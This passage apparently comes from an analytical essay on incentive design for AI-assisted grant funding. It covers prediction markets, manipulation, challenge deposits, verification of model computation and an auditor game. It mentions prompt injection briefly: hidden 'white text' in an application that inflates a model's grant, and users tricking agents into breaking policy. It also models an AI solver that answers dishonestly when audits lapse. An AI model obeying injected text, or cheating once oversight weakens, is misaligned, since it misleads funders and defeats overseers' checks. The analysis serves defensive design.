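So the fund has to provide the money. It can do this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. The best-known design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Wang and Yu (2026) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*. The program keeps count of how many tokens it has sold on each of n outcomes, q₁ to qₙ, and calculates

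C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Each buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

so the prices always add up to 1. The fund chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

In an example market on whether the jury will strike out application 17, b is $100 and both outcomes start at 50 cents. One trader buys 100 "yes" tokens for $62, which raises the price of "yes" to 73 cents. A second buys 200 more for about $174, raising it to 95 cents. A third buys 100 "no" tokens for $8, which lowers the price of "yes" to 88 cents. The program has now collected about $243. It will owe $300 and lose $57 if the jury strikes out the application, or owe $100 and make $143 if the jury upholds it.

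If all outcomes start at the same price, the program can lose at most b ln n, which is $100 × ln 2, or about $69, for this market. With the same b, the limit would be about $458 for a single market dividing money among 98 projects. The limit also applies when tokens pay fractions of a dollar, as they do in deep funding.

A trader who moves the price of the correct outcome from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p), and a trader who moves it the wrong way loses by the same formula. The fund therefore pays only for the overall improvement in the forecast between the first price and the last. If "yes" turns out to be right, the fund can lose up to $161 when the price started at 20 cents, but only $22 when it started at 80 cents. Niemerg used AI-generated weights as starting prices for the dependencies to reduce the losses of whoever supplies the liquidity. The drawback is that traders who think the starting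 prices are probably right have less reason to look for wrong ones.

### Why small errors survive

The fund's choice of b is a compromise. Suppose the strike-out token costs 20 cents when a speculator spots the white text in application 17. The second column shows how far a $50 purchase moves the price. The third shows the speculator's profit from raising the price to 95 cents if the jury then strikes out the application. The last column shows the most the fund could lose on 200 such markets that all start at 50 cents.

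| b | Price after a $50 purchase | Profit from correcting the price | Fund's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 99 cents | $16 | $1,386 |
| $100 | 51 cents | $156 | $13,863 |
| $1,000 | 24 cents | $1,558 | $138,629 |

When b is $10, nobody will read an application carefully if doing so takes $50 worth of time, and anyone with $50 can push the price almost anywhere. When b is $1,000, the reward is generous, but the fund risks 14 per cent of its $1 million, and the speculator needs about $2,800 to make the full correction.

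These profits also depend on the jury evaluating the application. If the jury evaluates only one application in ten, and tokens pay only on those, the expected profit falls from $156 to about $16. The fund's expected losses fall by the same factor, so it could raise b tenfold for the same expected cost. But then the speculator would need ten times as much money to correct the price.

Waiting for a payout also costs traders the return they could earn elsewhere. A trader who pays 78 cents for a token that will pay 80 cents in a year earns 2.6 per cent, and a savings account may pay more. Small pricing errors in slow markets can therefore persist even when everyone knows about them. Traders can also lose money when they judge a project correctly but the jury disagrees. According to Niemerg, jurors in deep funding's trial disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which of two projects deserved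 more.

Traders may also neglect the projects that most need checking. The blockchain storage network Filecoin ran two markets alongside a 2025 grant round, one on which projects would be in the top 10 per cent by funding and the other on which would be in the bottom 10 per cent. The organisers report in *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* that the market on top projects drew notably more trading. If that is typical, an undeserved small grant may attract hardly any attention.

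### What deep funding's markets have done so far

In the trial of late 2025, traders bet more than $10,000 on predictions about 45 code repositories, and the organisers settled the bets using the jury's 700 comparisons. They had given ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit, three lost a little, and the organisers gave no result for the other two.

The organisers had also put in about $44,000 of liquidity and got about $38,000 back. They treat the $6,000 loss as the cost of the information, or about $133 per repository, provided that the final prices were more accurate than the starting ones. The loss is some evidence that they were, because a market maker of this sort loses money overall, before fees, only when trading has moved its prices closer to the eventual payouts, at least by the measure built into its pricing formula. However, the organisers didn't publish how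 close the final prices came to the jury's weights, or whether they beat the winning model from the contest held on the same data, so it is hard to say whether $6,000 was a good price.

The trial used a version of the market maker from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, instead of Hanson's rule. This version supplies liquidity only within a set range of prices. The organisers found that the amount of liquidity had too much influence on the result. Prices hardly moved when there was too much and swung wildly when there was too little. They want to try a variant of Hanson's rule in which b grows as people trade, so that the price is easy to move at first and becomes harder to move later.

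GG24 was the first round in which market prices were supposed to decide who got the money. The $350,000 came from Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation, according to Gitcoin's *About This Round*. By the spring 2026 update, traders had bet only about $1,500, although 98 repositories each had an originality market and there were thousands of dependencies to price. Most prices must have stayed close to where the organisers' models had set them, so at that point the round was close to a model contest with little trading.

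To attract more traders, the market's operator, Seer, offered credits to those who did well. Traders could keep any profits and, if they lost, had to return only what was left. The credits weaken the main advantage of betting over prizes. A trader who bets a $500 credit on a double-or-nothing coin flip has an even chance of making $500, and otherwise loses only Seer's money. The credits may still be worth offering to get a market started, but profits made with them are weaker evidence of skill.

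The organisers planned to settle the GG24 bets and publish the jury's evaluations after Gitcoin's next round, GG25. Model builders were still entering the related contest in mid-2026, and one of them noted in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that some of the jury's data was being held back for the final scoring. The organisers don't appear to have announced the final grants or the traders' profits and losses since. Bets on jury scores have been settled once, in the trial, but no published results yet show that the markets divide money well.

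### Can a manipulator hold the price in the wrong place?

The claim that manipulators help honest traders has some support. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), by Hanson and Ryan Oprea, models a market in which one trader wants to push the price towards a target that the others don't know. The manipulator's losses make being informed more profitable, so more traders pay to become informed, and the price can become more accurate on average. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter (2006), some traders earned extra money for distorting the price. The others expected this and adjusted the offers they accepted, and prices were no less accurate.

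These results depend on other traders who notice and have the money and motive to respond, and real markets often lack them. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move, but a market on the originality of an obscure code library usually has none of these.

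Large sums don't guarantee a quick correction either. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied trading on the 2012 US presidential election at Intrade, then a popular betting site. One trader lost nearly $4 million backing Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign, while Romney's price stayed higher there than on a rival exchange. The trader may have been trying to make the campaign look stronger than it was, but someone convinced Romney would win could have made the same bets.

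In deep funding, a manipulator can recover its trading losses directly through the extra funding it receives. Suppose go-ethereum is due $35,000 before any money goes to its dependencies, and its true originality is 0.80. Pushing the UP price to 0.95 would let it keep an extra $5,250. If the market used Hanson's rule with b at $1,000, buying enough UP tokens to do this would cost $1,386. If the jury scored the project at 0.80, the tokens would pay back about $1,246, for a trading loss of about $140. If the jury evaluates only one project in ten, the expected loss falls to about $14.

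A speculator can sell until the price is back at 0.80 and take that $140. The project can then push the price up again, and would have to do this 38 times before its losses exceeded the extra grant. It could also wait until the last minute, when nobody has time to respond. b would have to be about $37,600 to make a single push unprofitable through liquidity alone, even if the jury were certain to look. The fund could then lose up to $26,000 on this one market to protect $5,250.

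The better defence is to make manipulating the price useless. Yeung and colleagues propose that jurors review projects whose prices are volatile or show signs of manipulation, and that the jury's score replace the price. A project that paid to raise its own price would then get no extra money. The fund could also use an average price over several weeks, or stop trading at a random moment, so that last-minute manipulation has little effect.

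Another option is to run markets alongside an ordinary grant round, without using their prices to set the grants. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* proposes this, with traders predicting how much each project will receive. The organisers could investigate grants that are much larger than the market predicted, as they could with the models' predictions. A project would gain little by moving the price, except perhaps to make a suspicious grant look expected. However, the market would no longer correct anything by itself.

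Wang and Yu list manipulation among the open problems in market design. They ask whether a market maker could distinguish traders who want a profit from traders who want a particular outcome. When the project buys its own UP token, its order looks the same as one from an honest trader who thinks the project is underrated.

### Betting on a failure and then causing it

Someone who will profit from a failure may find it easier to cause one than to discover one. In April 2017 a man bought options that would pay if shares in the German football club Borussia Dortmund fell, and then bombed the team's bus. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder.

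The equivalent in a grant fund would be less violent and harder to trace. Suppose application 17 is honest, so the token that pays if the jury strikes it out costs only 5 cents. The application includes public documentation that strangers can edit. A speculator buys the token, adds the white text to the documentation and waits for the jury. This sabotage is more profitable when the application is more trusted, because the token starts at a lower price. With b at $100, raising the price from 5 to 95 cents earns about $294, while raising it from 50 to 95 cents, as with a doubtful application, earns only $64.

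A submitter can enter a model with a weakness that only they know about, then bet against its answers under another name.

Freezing a copy of every application before trading opens would stop the first kind of sabotage, if the jury judged only the frozen copy. It wouldn't stop the second kind, because the weakness would already be in the frozen copy. To deter that, the fund could require each submitter to put down a deposit larger than anyone could win by betting against the entry. With the figures above, the deposit would need to be about $300 for each answer the submitter could spoil.

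The fund can also keep b low. Traders can use false identities to get around a limit on each person's bets, but a market maker using Hanson's rule pays the same total for moving a price, however many names a trader uses. Unfortunately, this total is also the reward for honest discovery, so someone who plants the white text can earn the same $294 as someone who finds it. To treat them differently, the fund needs measures outside the market, such as records of who edited the documentation and a rule cancelling the winnings of anyone who caused the fault.

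### Trading on knowledge of the jury

A juror who has already scored a project knows something that other traders could not learn through research. Trading on such inside knowledge has become a problem on the large public markets. In April 2026 US prosecutors indicted a special forces soldier over a bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The bet, of about $30,000, had paid more than $400,000.

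In GG24, anyone with a registered Ethereum name could submit evaluations, and the organisers collected them for months while the markets were open. By the spring update, they had about 50 originality judgments for 98 projects. Some projects must have had none and others only one, so a single evaluator could know, or choose, the score that would settle a market. The app limited this by randomly selecting the three projects each person judged for originality. A committee of three decided which evaluations had good enough reasons to count. This makes it harder to get a dishonest score counted, but it also gives the committee members, whose names are public, the best information.

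The model contests leaked some of the same information through the leaderboard and the early release of jury weights. If the corresponding markets were still open, anyone could have bought the underpriced tokens and waited. Prices would have become more accurate, but only because traders were copying numbers the jury had already produced, and their profits would have come out of the fund's liquidity.

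The fund can forbid jurors and organisers to trade, but it will struggle to enforce this when traders are anonymous. Hiding the jurors' names at least makes it harder for traders to bribe or threaten them. Gamblers have already threatened journalists whose reports could settle a bet. It would be more reliable to close the market before choosing the jurors and collecting their scores. No juror could then trade on the scores, although someone who expected to be chosen could still bet beforehand and score the answer to suit their bet. Drawing the jurors at random from a large pool would make that a poor gamble. The drawback of closing the market first is that traders' money stays locked up until the jury has done all its work.

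## Deposits and rewards for challenging an answer

A speculator who bets against application 17 may wait a long time for the jury to review it, and in most rounds the jury never does. A challenger can force the jury to review an answer by explaining what is wrong with it and putting down a deposit, and whoever loses the dispute pays.

### From a posted answer to a verdict

The betting site Polymarket settles many of its markets this way, through a blockchain service called UMA. After an event ends, somebody posts a result along with a deposit, usually $750. Other people then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the result stands, and the person who posted it gets the deposit back plus a reward. A challenger must post an equal deposit. The two sides then present evidence for a day or two, after which holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer over about two more days.

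The winner of a challenge gets their own deposit back and half of the loser's. In an example from UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, each side deposits $10,000. The winner receives $15,000 and UMA keeps $5,000.

Voters look only at the answers that somebody disputes, which saves a lot of work. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1 per cent of those UMA settled. That could mean nearly all the answers were right, or that few people were checking them.

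A two-hour challenge period is long enough to check who won a football match. UMA suggests a day or more for insurance claims, because they involve large sums and need careful thought, and the claimant can usually wait. A grant fund also needs a longer period, since nobody can read 200 applications in two hours, and applicants who have already waited weeks can wait a little longer.

### Flags and paid evaluations

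Buterin has suggested letting anyone flag an AI answer as wrong. The person who flags it earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if the jury disagrees. The fund can pay the reward, so this works even when the submitter has put down no deposit.

For grant figures, the rule also needs a margin of error. If the model gives $12,000 to project 17, a jury working independently will almost never arrive at exactly that amount, so without a margin nearly every flag would succeed. The fund might count a figure as wrong only if the jury's figure is less than half or more than double the model's.

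In deep funding, anyone who thinks a project's share is wrong can trade against it or pay for the jury to evaluate it. Yeung and colleagues expect few people to pay, because the possibility of a jury evaluation should discourage manipulation. They would pay the jurors from confiscated deposits or outside funding. They also want a deposit from anyone who adds a new dependency to a project's list. That person loses the deposit if the dependency doesn't make the top 128.

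Their proposal sets no reward for someone who pays for an evaluation and turns out to be right, so the money has to come from elsewhere, such as a bet. The trader in the last section stood to make $300 if the jury evaluated project 17 and scored it at 0.80, but the chance of an evaluation was only about one in ten. If the trader could pay $100 for an evaluation, the bet would become much more attractive. However, the fund would have to let paid evaluations settle bets, which would bring back the price distortion that random checks avoid.

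Without the bets, projects that think their own grants are too small are the most likely to pay a jury. A rival's inflated grant costs each of the other projects too little to justify paying one.

### When a challenge pays

Suppose a successful challenger earns a reward R, an unsuccessful one loses a deposit D, and checking the answer costs F either way. If the chance of success is p, the challenger's expected profit is

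pR − (1 − p)D − F

The challenge is worth making if p is at least

(D + F) / (R + D)

With a reward of $100, a deposit of $50 and a checking cost of $10, this is 60/150, or 40 per cent. The table shows how the terms change the result. The last row uses Polymarket's usual deposits and the same $10 checking cost.

| Reward | Challenger's deposit | Checking cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
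| $100 | $50 | $10 | 40% |
| $100 | none | $10 | 10% |
| $300 | $50 | $10 | 17% |
| $375 | $750 | $10 | 68% |

To expect a profit, Polymarket's challengers need to be more than two-thirds sure of winning, because they risk $750 to win $375. If the winner took the loser's whole deposit, challengers would need to be only a little more than half sure. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), a proposal for settling claims about damage by AI agents, reaches the same figure when deposits are equal and checking costs little. It adds that a smaller deposit for challengers would lower the threshold but invite frivolous disputes. Some people on Polymarket will challenge when they are less than two-thirds sure, because they hold tokens that a wrong result would make worthless.

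The right deposit also depends on how consistent the jury is. Suppose a jury as inconsistent as the one in deep funding's trial overturns 40 per cent of reasonable answers. With a $100 reward and a $50 deposit, someone who challenges answers at random makes an average of $10 per challenge (0.4 × $100 − 0.6 × $50). The fund would have to raise the deposit above $67 to make this unprofitable, which would also put off some people who have found real mistakes.

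Like bets, rewards can tempt people to cause the errors they report. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a user who thinks an AI agent has broken one of its provider's promises puts down a deposit to make a claim. If an independent verifier agrees, the user gets the deposit back with compensation. Otherwise the provider keeps it. A dishonest user could trick the agent into breaking the promise with a prompt injection, and the scheme would still pay. Its designers accept this because they think an agent should keep to its policy whatever a user types. That makes sense when the provider is responsible for the agent's defences, but a grant fund with the same rule could reward the person who planted the white text.

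### How large the submitter's deposit must be

In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a general system for challenging work done by AI agents. An agent that takes on a task puts down a deposit and posts its result with supporting evidence. Anyone can challenge the result, and one or more verifiers decide who is right. Others can then challenge that ruling, and the verifiers lose their own deposits if they got it wrong. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a set time.

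The system rests on the condition

B > F / P_e

where B is the deposit, F is the cost of checking and P_e is the chance that the result is wrong. If checking costs $10 and one result in 20 is wrong, the deposit has to be more than $200. Someone who checks 20 results will spend $200 and find one error on average, so a smaller deposit wouldn't cover the cost.

Shi and Joo note that requiring challengers to put down a deposit would raise this minimum. By their formula, a $50 deposit raises it from $200 to $1,150. But the formula assumes the challenger disputes every result and loses the deposit on 19 out of 20. A sensible challenger would check each result first and dispute only the bad one, so the minimum should be much closer to $200 as long as the verifiers are reliable.

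They conclude that nobody has a rational reason to cheat when this condition holds. That doesn't follow, because the condition compares the deposit with the cost of checking and leaves out how much the cheater could gain. Suppose an applicant pays a submitter $20,000 to inflate a grant. A deposit of $250 would satisfy the condition, but the submitter would still be $19,750 better off after losing it.

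To deter the submitter, the expected loss has to exceed the $20,000 bribe. If the fund catches cheats with probability d and the submitter keeps the bribe either way, the deposit must be more than $20,000/d. The deposit must therefore exceed $40,000 if the fund catches half of all cheats, and $400,000 if it catches one in 20.

Someone who cheats to save on computing costs is much easier to deter. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that promises to run a large model and secretly runs a cheaper one. To deter this, the penalty must exceed the amount saved divided by the difference between two probabilities: the chance that a cheat is caught and the chance that an honest company is punished by mistake. If the company saves $1 per request, 5 per cent of cheats are caught and no honest company is punished, the penalty must exceed $20. If 1 per cent of honest runs are punished,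 it must exceed $25.

UMA warns that large deposits tie up the money of people who post answers often, and that some challengers won't be able to match them. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it, requires 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) from anyone who posts a result. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, attackers have to spend about ten times as much as defenders, but defenders would still need about $100 million to fight off a $1 billion attack. They would get that money back after winning. Arbitrum lets strangers pool their money to meet these costs.

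This approach works less well when less money is at stake. Arbitrum's developers recommended that a smaller network, Nova, keep accepting results only from approved participants. Nova held about $46 million, compared with about $17 billion on the main network, and deposits large enough to prevent attacks would have been a significant share of Nova's total. A grant fund with $1 million to give away has even less money than Nova did.

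The fund could instead restrict who may submit answers and let anyone challenge them. UMA added this option in August 2025 to reduce careless and premature answers (UMA, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025). But restricting submitters gives up some of the variety that open entry was supposed to provide.

### Cheaters who challenge themselves

Suppose a submitter posts a bad answer with a $1,000 deposit, and an honest challenger notices. The submitter quickly makes the same challenge from a second account and arranges to lose to that account first. If the winner gets the whole deposit, the submitter gets the $1,000 back, and the honest challenger gets nothing for the work of checking.

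Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, analyses how cheaters in networks like Arbitrum can recover some or all of their deposit by challenging themselves. If the winning challenger receives a share α of the deposit D, a cheater who wins their own challenge loses only (1 − α)D. With a $1,000 deposit, that is $500 when α is 0.5 and nothing when α is 1.

UMA says this is why it keeps half of the loser's deposit. Arbitrum goes much further, sending confiscated deposits to its treasury and guaranteeing defenders only 1 per cent, because an attacker could otherwise profit by also playing the honest side. *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, a review of Arbitrum's design, raises the same concern about collusion between challengers.

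A tiny reward is enough for Arbitrum because its disputes are about computations with one right answer. Honest defenders can be confident of winning and getting their deposits back, and the most demanding step of a dispute costs about $2.50 in rented computing. But someone who challenges a grant has to persuade a jury and could lose even with a good case. By the formula above, a challenger who risks $50 for a $10 reward would need to be at least 83 per cent sure of winning, even if checking were free.

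A cheater can get most of the deposit back even without a second account. Suppose several honest people have challenged the same answer, and only the first to finish their dispute gets paid. The cheater can influence who finishes first by choosing which dispute to lose first, and can auction that place to the challengers. The challenger who gets paid will collect about $1,000, so the bidders will offer nearly that much.

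Lee calculates the cheater's expected loss in such an auction as

(1 − α)D + 2μ / (n + 1)

where n is the number of bidders and μ is the range of their valuations. Suppose the winner gets the full $1,000 deposit and the valuations are spread over a range of $30. With five bidders, the cheater expects to lose only $10. With 29 bidders, the expected loss falls to $2. More challengers, or a larger reward for the winner, can therefore make cheating cheaper. This is a mathematical result, and Lee doesn't report anyone running such an auction in practice.

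Lee suggests two remedies. The first is to hold the reward until the challenge period ends and then pay it out by a fixed rule, so that finishing first brings no advantage. But people could still copy a challenge as soon as they saw it and claim part of the reward. The second is to have challengers submit sealed decisions and reveal them only after the deadline. This prevents copying but adds a step, and the presence of a sealed message may itself reveal that someone has found an error. Requiring everyone to submit a sealed message in every round, even if it only says "no challenge", would reveal less.

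### Paying every valid challenger

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, look for rules that work even when some challengers are the cheater's accomplices. They want to ensure that honest challengers who expose a bad answer don't lose money on average, and that the cheater and accomplices together lose at least a certain fraction of the deposit.

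Paying only one winner makes this difficult or impossible, depending on who decides which challenge comes first:

- If the cheater can sell first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because the money goes back to the cheater. Honest challengers earn nothing and lose what they spent on checking.
- If an outsider sells first place, as the operators who arrange transactions do on many blockchains, competition pushes the price up to nearly the full reward. The winner has too little left to cover the cost of checking.
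- If the winner is random, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers. Suppose it costs each of them $20 to find the error and the winner another $10 to see the dispute through. With ten challengers, the reward has to be at least $210. With 100, it has to be $2,010, which is more than a $1,000 deposit can pay.

Some working systems do pay a single winner. Base, another network built on Ethereum, generally gives the deposit behind a wrong claim to only one of the participants who countered it, according to its *Bond Incentives*.

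Lee and colleagues propose splitting the reward equally among everyone who makes a valid challenge, and burning (destroying) the rest of the deposit. Being first then has almost no value. Burning also prevents the cheater from recovering the whole deposit through accomplices.

If N challengers each spend c, a fraction φ of them are accomplices, and the cheater's side must lose at least a fraction η of the deposit D, the share paid out must satisfy

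Nc / D ≤ α ≤ (1 − η) / φ

and can't be more than 1. Take a deposit of $1,000 and ten challengers who spend $30 each. Four of them are accomplices, and the required loss is 70 per cent. The lower limit is 10 × 30/1,000 = 0.30, and the upper limit is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The table shows what happens at different values, leaving out the accomplices' own costs.

| Share paid out | Each challenger receives | Honest challenger's profit | Accomplices recover | Cheater's side loses |
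|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $20 | −$10 | $80 | $920 |
| 0.30 | $30 | $0 | $120 | $880 |
| 0.50 | $50 | $20 | $200 | $800 |
| 0.75 | $75 | $45 | $300 | $700 |
| 1.00 | $100 | $70 | $400 | $600 |

If winners receive only 20% of the losing deposit, honest challengers lose money and will stop challenging answers. If winners receive all of it, the accomplices recover too much. Paying half comfortably avoids both problems here, and it is also the share that UMA pays its single winner.

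Paying every challenger removes the race to be first, but the number of challengers still matters because the payouts have to cover everyone's costs. A $1,000 deposit can support at most 33 challengers who spend $30 each. Lee and colleagues show that under some conditions the minimum deposit depends only on the number of accomplices, but in this example that holds only while accomplices make up more than 30 per cent of the challengers. The fund could limit how many people it pays, but that would bring back the race. The cheater would have an advantage because they know about the error first and can prepare a challenge in advance.

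The calculation also assumes that accomplices are a minority, which is hard to guarantee when anyone can open several accounts. If the cheater in the example opens six more, ten of the 16 challengers will be accomplices. With half the deposit paid out, each challenger's share falls from $50 to $31.25, and the cheater's side loses $687.50 of the $1,000 deposit, slightly less than the required 70 per cent. Requiring deposits from challengers doesn't prevent this, because the accomplices' challenges are correct and they get their deposits back. But the cheater still loses at least the $500 that the fund burns, however many accounts they open.

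### When two honest computers get different answers

Everything so far assumes that somebody can tell whether an answer was wrong. If the complaint is that a company didn't run the model it promised, somebody can run the model again and compare the results, but a small difference doesn't prove the complaint, because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics chips split long sums into parts and add them in different orders, so two honest companies can get different totals.

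One solution, used in *EigenAI* (2026), is to force every computer to do the calculation in exactly the same way. If someone disputes a result, a committee runs the model again. If the results don't match, the operator loses their deposit, which the challenger and the committee share. Yao and colleagues object that this approach gives up much of the fast software that chip makers supply and restricts which hardware people can use. Their system, TAO, accepts small differences and tries to work out how large they can be when the operator is honest.

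They ran each model on four types of graphics chip with 50 inputs and recorded how much the results differed at every operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The typical difference was between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth. They then set the tolerance for each operation at three times the largest differences they had seen.

A challenger who gets a result outside the tolerance can start a dispute. The company divides the computation into parts, and the challenger identifies the first part whose output is too far off. They repeat this within that part until only one operation is left. The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, so splitting the computation in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds, while splitting it into 12 parts took about three.

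At that point, both sides agree on the inputs and disagree about one small calculation. A quick check can reject the company's output if it is further off than rounding could plausibly explain. If the output passes, a small committee can repeat the calculation and vote on whether the output falls within the tighter tolerance based on the tests. The committee needs much less computing power than the company, but most of its members have to be honest.

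Yao and colleagues also tried to cheat their own system by making small changes throughout the computation to alter the final answer. None of these attacks worked against the tighter tolerances on any of three models, even when they made the tolerances two or three times looser. With only the quick check, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs triggered no false disputes. The settings the system needs slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3 per cent, and the challenger in a dispute had to do between 0.4 and 1.2 times as much computing as running the model once.

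These results are good, but they answer a narrow question. New chips or software may produce differences that the original tests didn't cover, so somebody has to keep the tolerances up to date. When a language model writes one word at a time, a tiny difference can also change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the two resulting texts may then have little in common. Yao and colleagues suggest setting a rule for such near-ties in advance.

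TAO can show only that the company ran the promised model on the promised input, not that the answer was good. A challenger who uses TAO to dispute the inflated grant for application 17 will lose their deposit, because the company did run the model correctly on the white text.

Shi and Joo recognise part of this problem and limit their system to tasks where somebody can demonstrate an error at reasonable cost. Yet one of their examples is choosing a good set of software tools for a job, where a challenger could complain that the list leaves out a useful option. Assessing that complaint is much closer to judging a grant than to checking a sum, and the verifiers would need an agreed standard for how useful a missing tool has to be before leaving it out counts as an error.

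Checking the computation can even make the white-text attack easier. Challengers need the model to repeat a computation, so TAO works best with models that anyone can download, including applicants who want to rehearse the attack. Yao and colleagues suggest giving access only to authorised checkers when the model has to stay confidential. This would make rehearsing harder, but applicants who suspected cheating would have to rely on those checkers instead of checking the result themselves.

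## Why checkers stop checking when errors are rare, and what restores the incentive

A challenger who spends $10 on checking an answer and earns $300 for finding an error makes money as long as more than one answer in 30 is wrong. Suppose the fund's deposits deter most cheats, so that only one answer in 100 is wrong. The challenger would then spend $1,000 on checks for every $300 reward, so they stop checking. Once submitters notice that nobody is checking, they can take bribes again.

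Shi and Joo's deposit rule has the same problem. If each check costs $10, the minimum deposit rises from $200 when one answer in 20 is wrong to $20,000 when one in 2,000 is wrong. If deposits deter everyone from submitting wrong answers, no deposit is large enough to pay for the checks that deterrence depends on.

### Miners who had no reason to check

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, a study of Ethereum. At the time, the network relied on miners, who raced to add the next block of transactions to the shared record. The winner collected new coins and fees. The other miners were supposed to check the winner's block but got no reward for it (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*).

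That hardly mattered when a check took no time. But a miner who checked a slow block started late on the next one, while a miner who skipped the check might build on a block that everyone else rejected. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, attribute a July 2015 split in Bitcoin's record, which temporarily disrupted the whole network, to this dilemma.

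Challengers in a grant fund have even less reason to check than miners did, because an error they miss costs them nothing. Inviting more challengers doesn't necessarily help. If five people find the same error and share the $300, each gets $60, and checking pays only if more than one answer in six is wrong.

### Paying the people who catch offenders

Economists had already studied this problem in law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. A 50 per cent chance of a $40,000 fine deters someone indifferent to risk as much as a 1 per cent chance of a $2 million fine, but the second policy needs far fewer police. On this reasoning, the cheapest way to deter crime is to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely severely.

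Becker saw reasons not to go that far. The crime figures he cites suggest that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. Few submitters to a grant fund could put down $2 million. More importantly, a government can choose the chance of conviction by deciding how many police to hire, but a fund that relies on volunteers leaves the chance of catching an error to strangers, who check only when they expect to profit.

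Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, described two ways to pay enforcers. One is to monitor their work and pay them a wage good enough that they want to keep the job. The other is to give them a share of what the offender pays, as the fund does with its challengers. In the competitive version, whoever first reports an offence collects the fine.

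A sole enforcer who is paid per detection has a reason to hold back, because strong deterrence would reduce its revenue. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* makes this argument with a model of private law enforcement, and the idea goes back to Polinsky in 1980. A firm that did most of the fund's checking would similarly earn more if a few people kept cheating. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to Becker and Stigler, Landes and Posner argued that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer cases than Becker and Stigler had believed.

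### A game between a solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a game between two AI models. The solver plays the submitter and gives an honest or dishonest answer. The auditor plays the challenger and either accepts the answer or sends it to a judge.

The solver receives r_A if the judge approves the answer or never sees it, and r_M if the judge finds it dishonest. Dishonesty also brings an extra gain Ω, such as a bribe or the effort saved by guessing. If the auditor sends a share a of the answers to the judge, the solver's advantage from being honest is

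a(r_A − r_M) − Ω

The auditor pays r_audit for each audit, earns r_catch for catching a dishonest answer and loses r_fp for a false alarm. If a share h of the answers is honest, the average profit from an audit is

r_catch − r_audit − h(r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose the solver is always honest. Audits then only lose money, so the auditor stops. But once the auditor stops, the solver gains Ω by cheating, which makes audits profitable again. If the auditor then checks everything, the solver goes back to being honest. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which both expressions equal zero:

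h = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

a = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The solver's honesty depends only on the auditor's payments, and the amount of auditing depends only on the solver's payments. In the first row of the table, the solver gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 if caught. The other rows change one payment at a time. The last column shows unaudited dishonest answers as a share of all answers.

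| Change | Catch reward | Audit cost | False-alarm penalty | Solver's loss if caught | Honest | Audited | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Double the solver's loss | 10 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Double the catch reward | 20 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 76% | 20% | 19% |
| Make audits free | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 67% | 20% | 27% |
| Drop the false-alarm penalty | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 20% | 8% |

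Doubling the solver's penalty halves the auditing and leaves honesty at 60 per cent, so more dishonest answers get through than before. Doubling the catch reward raises honesty to 76 per cent. But making errors rare this way gets expensive, because 99 per cent honesty would require a catch reward of 595.

Dropping the false-alarm penalty does more good than making audits free. The deposits that protect the jury from nuisance challenges therefore also protect cheats.

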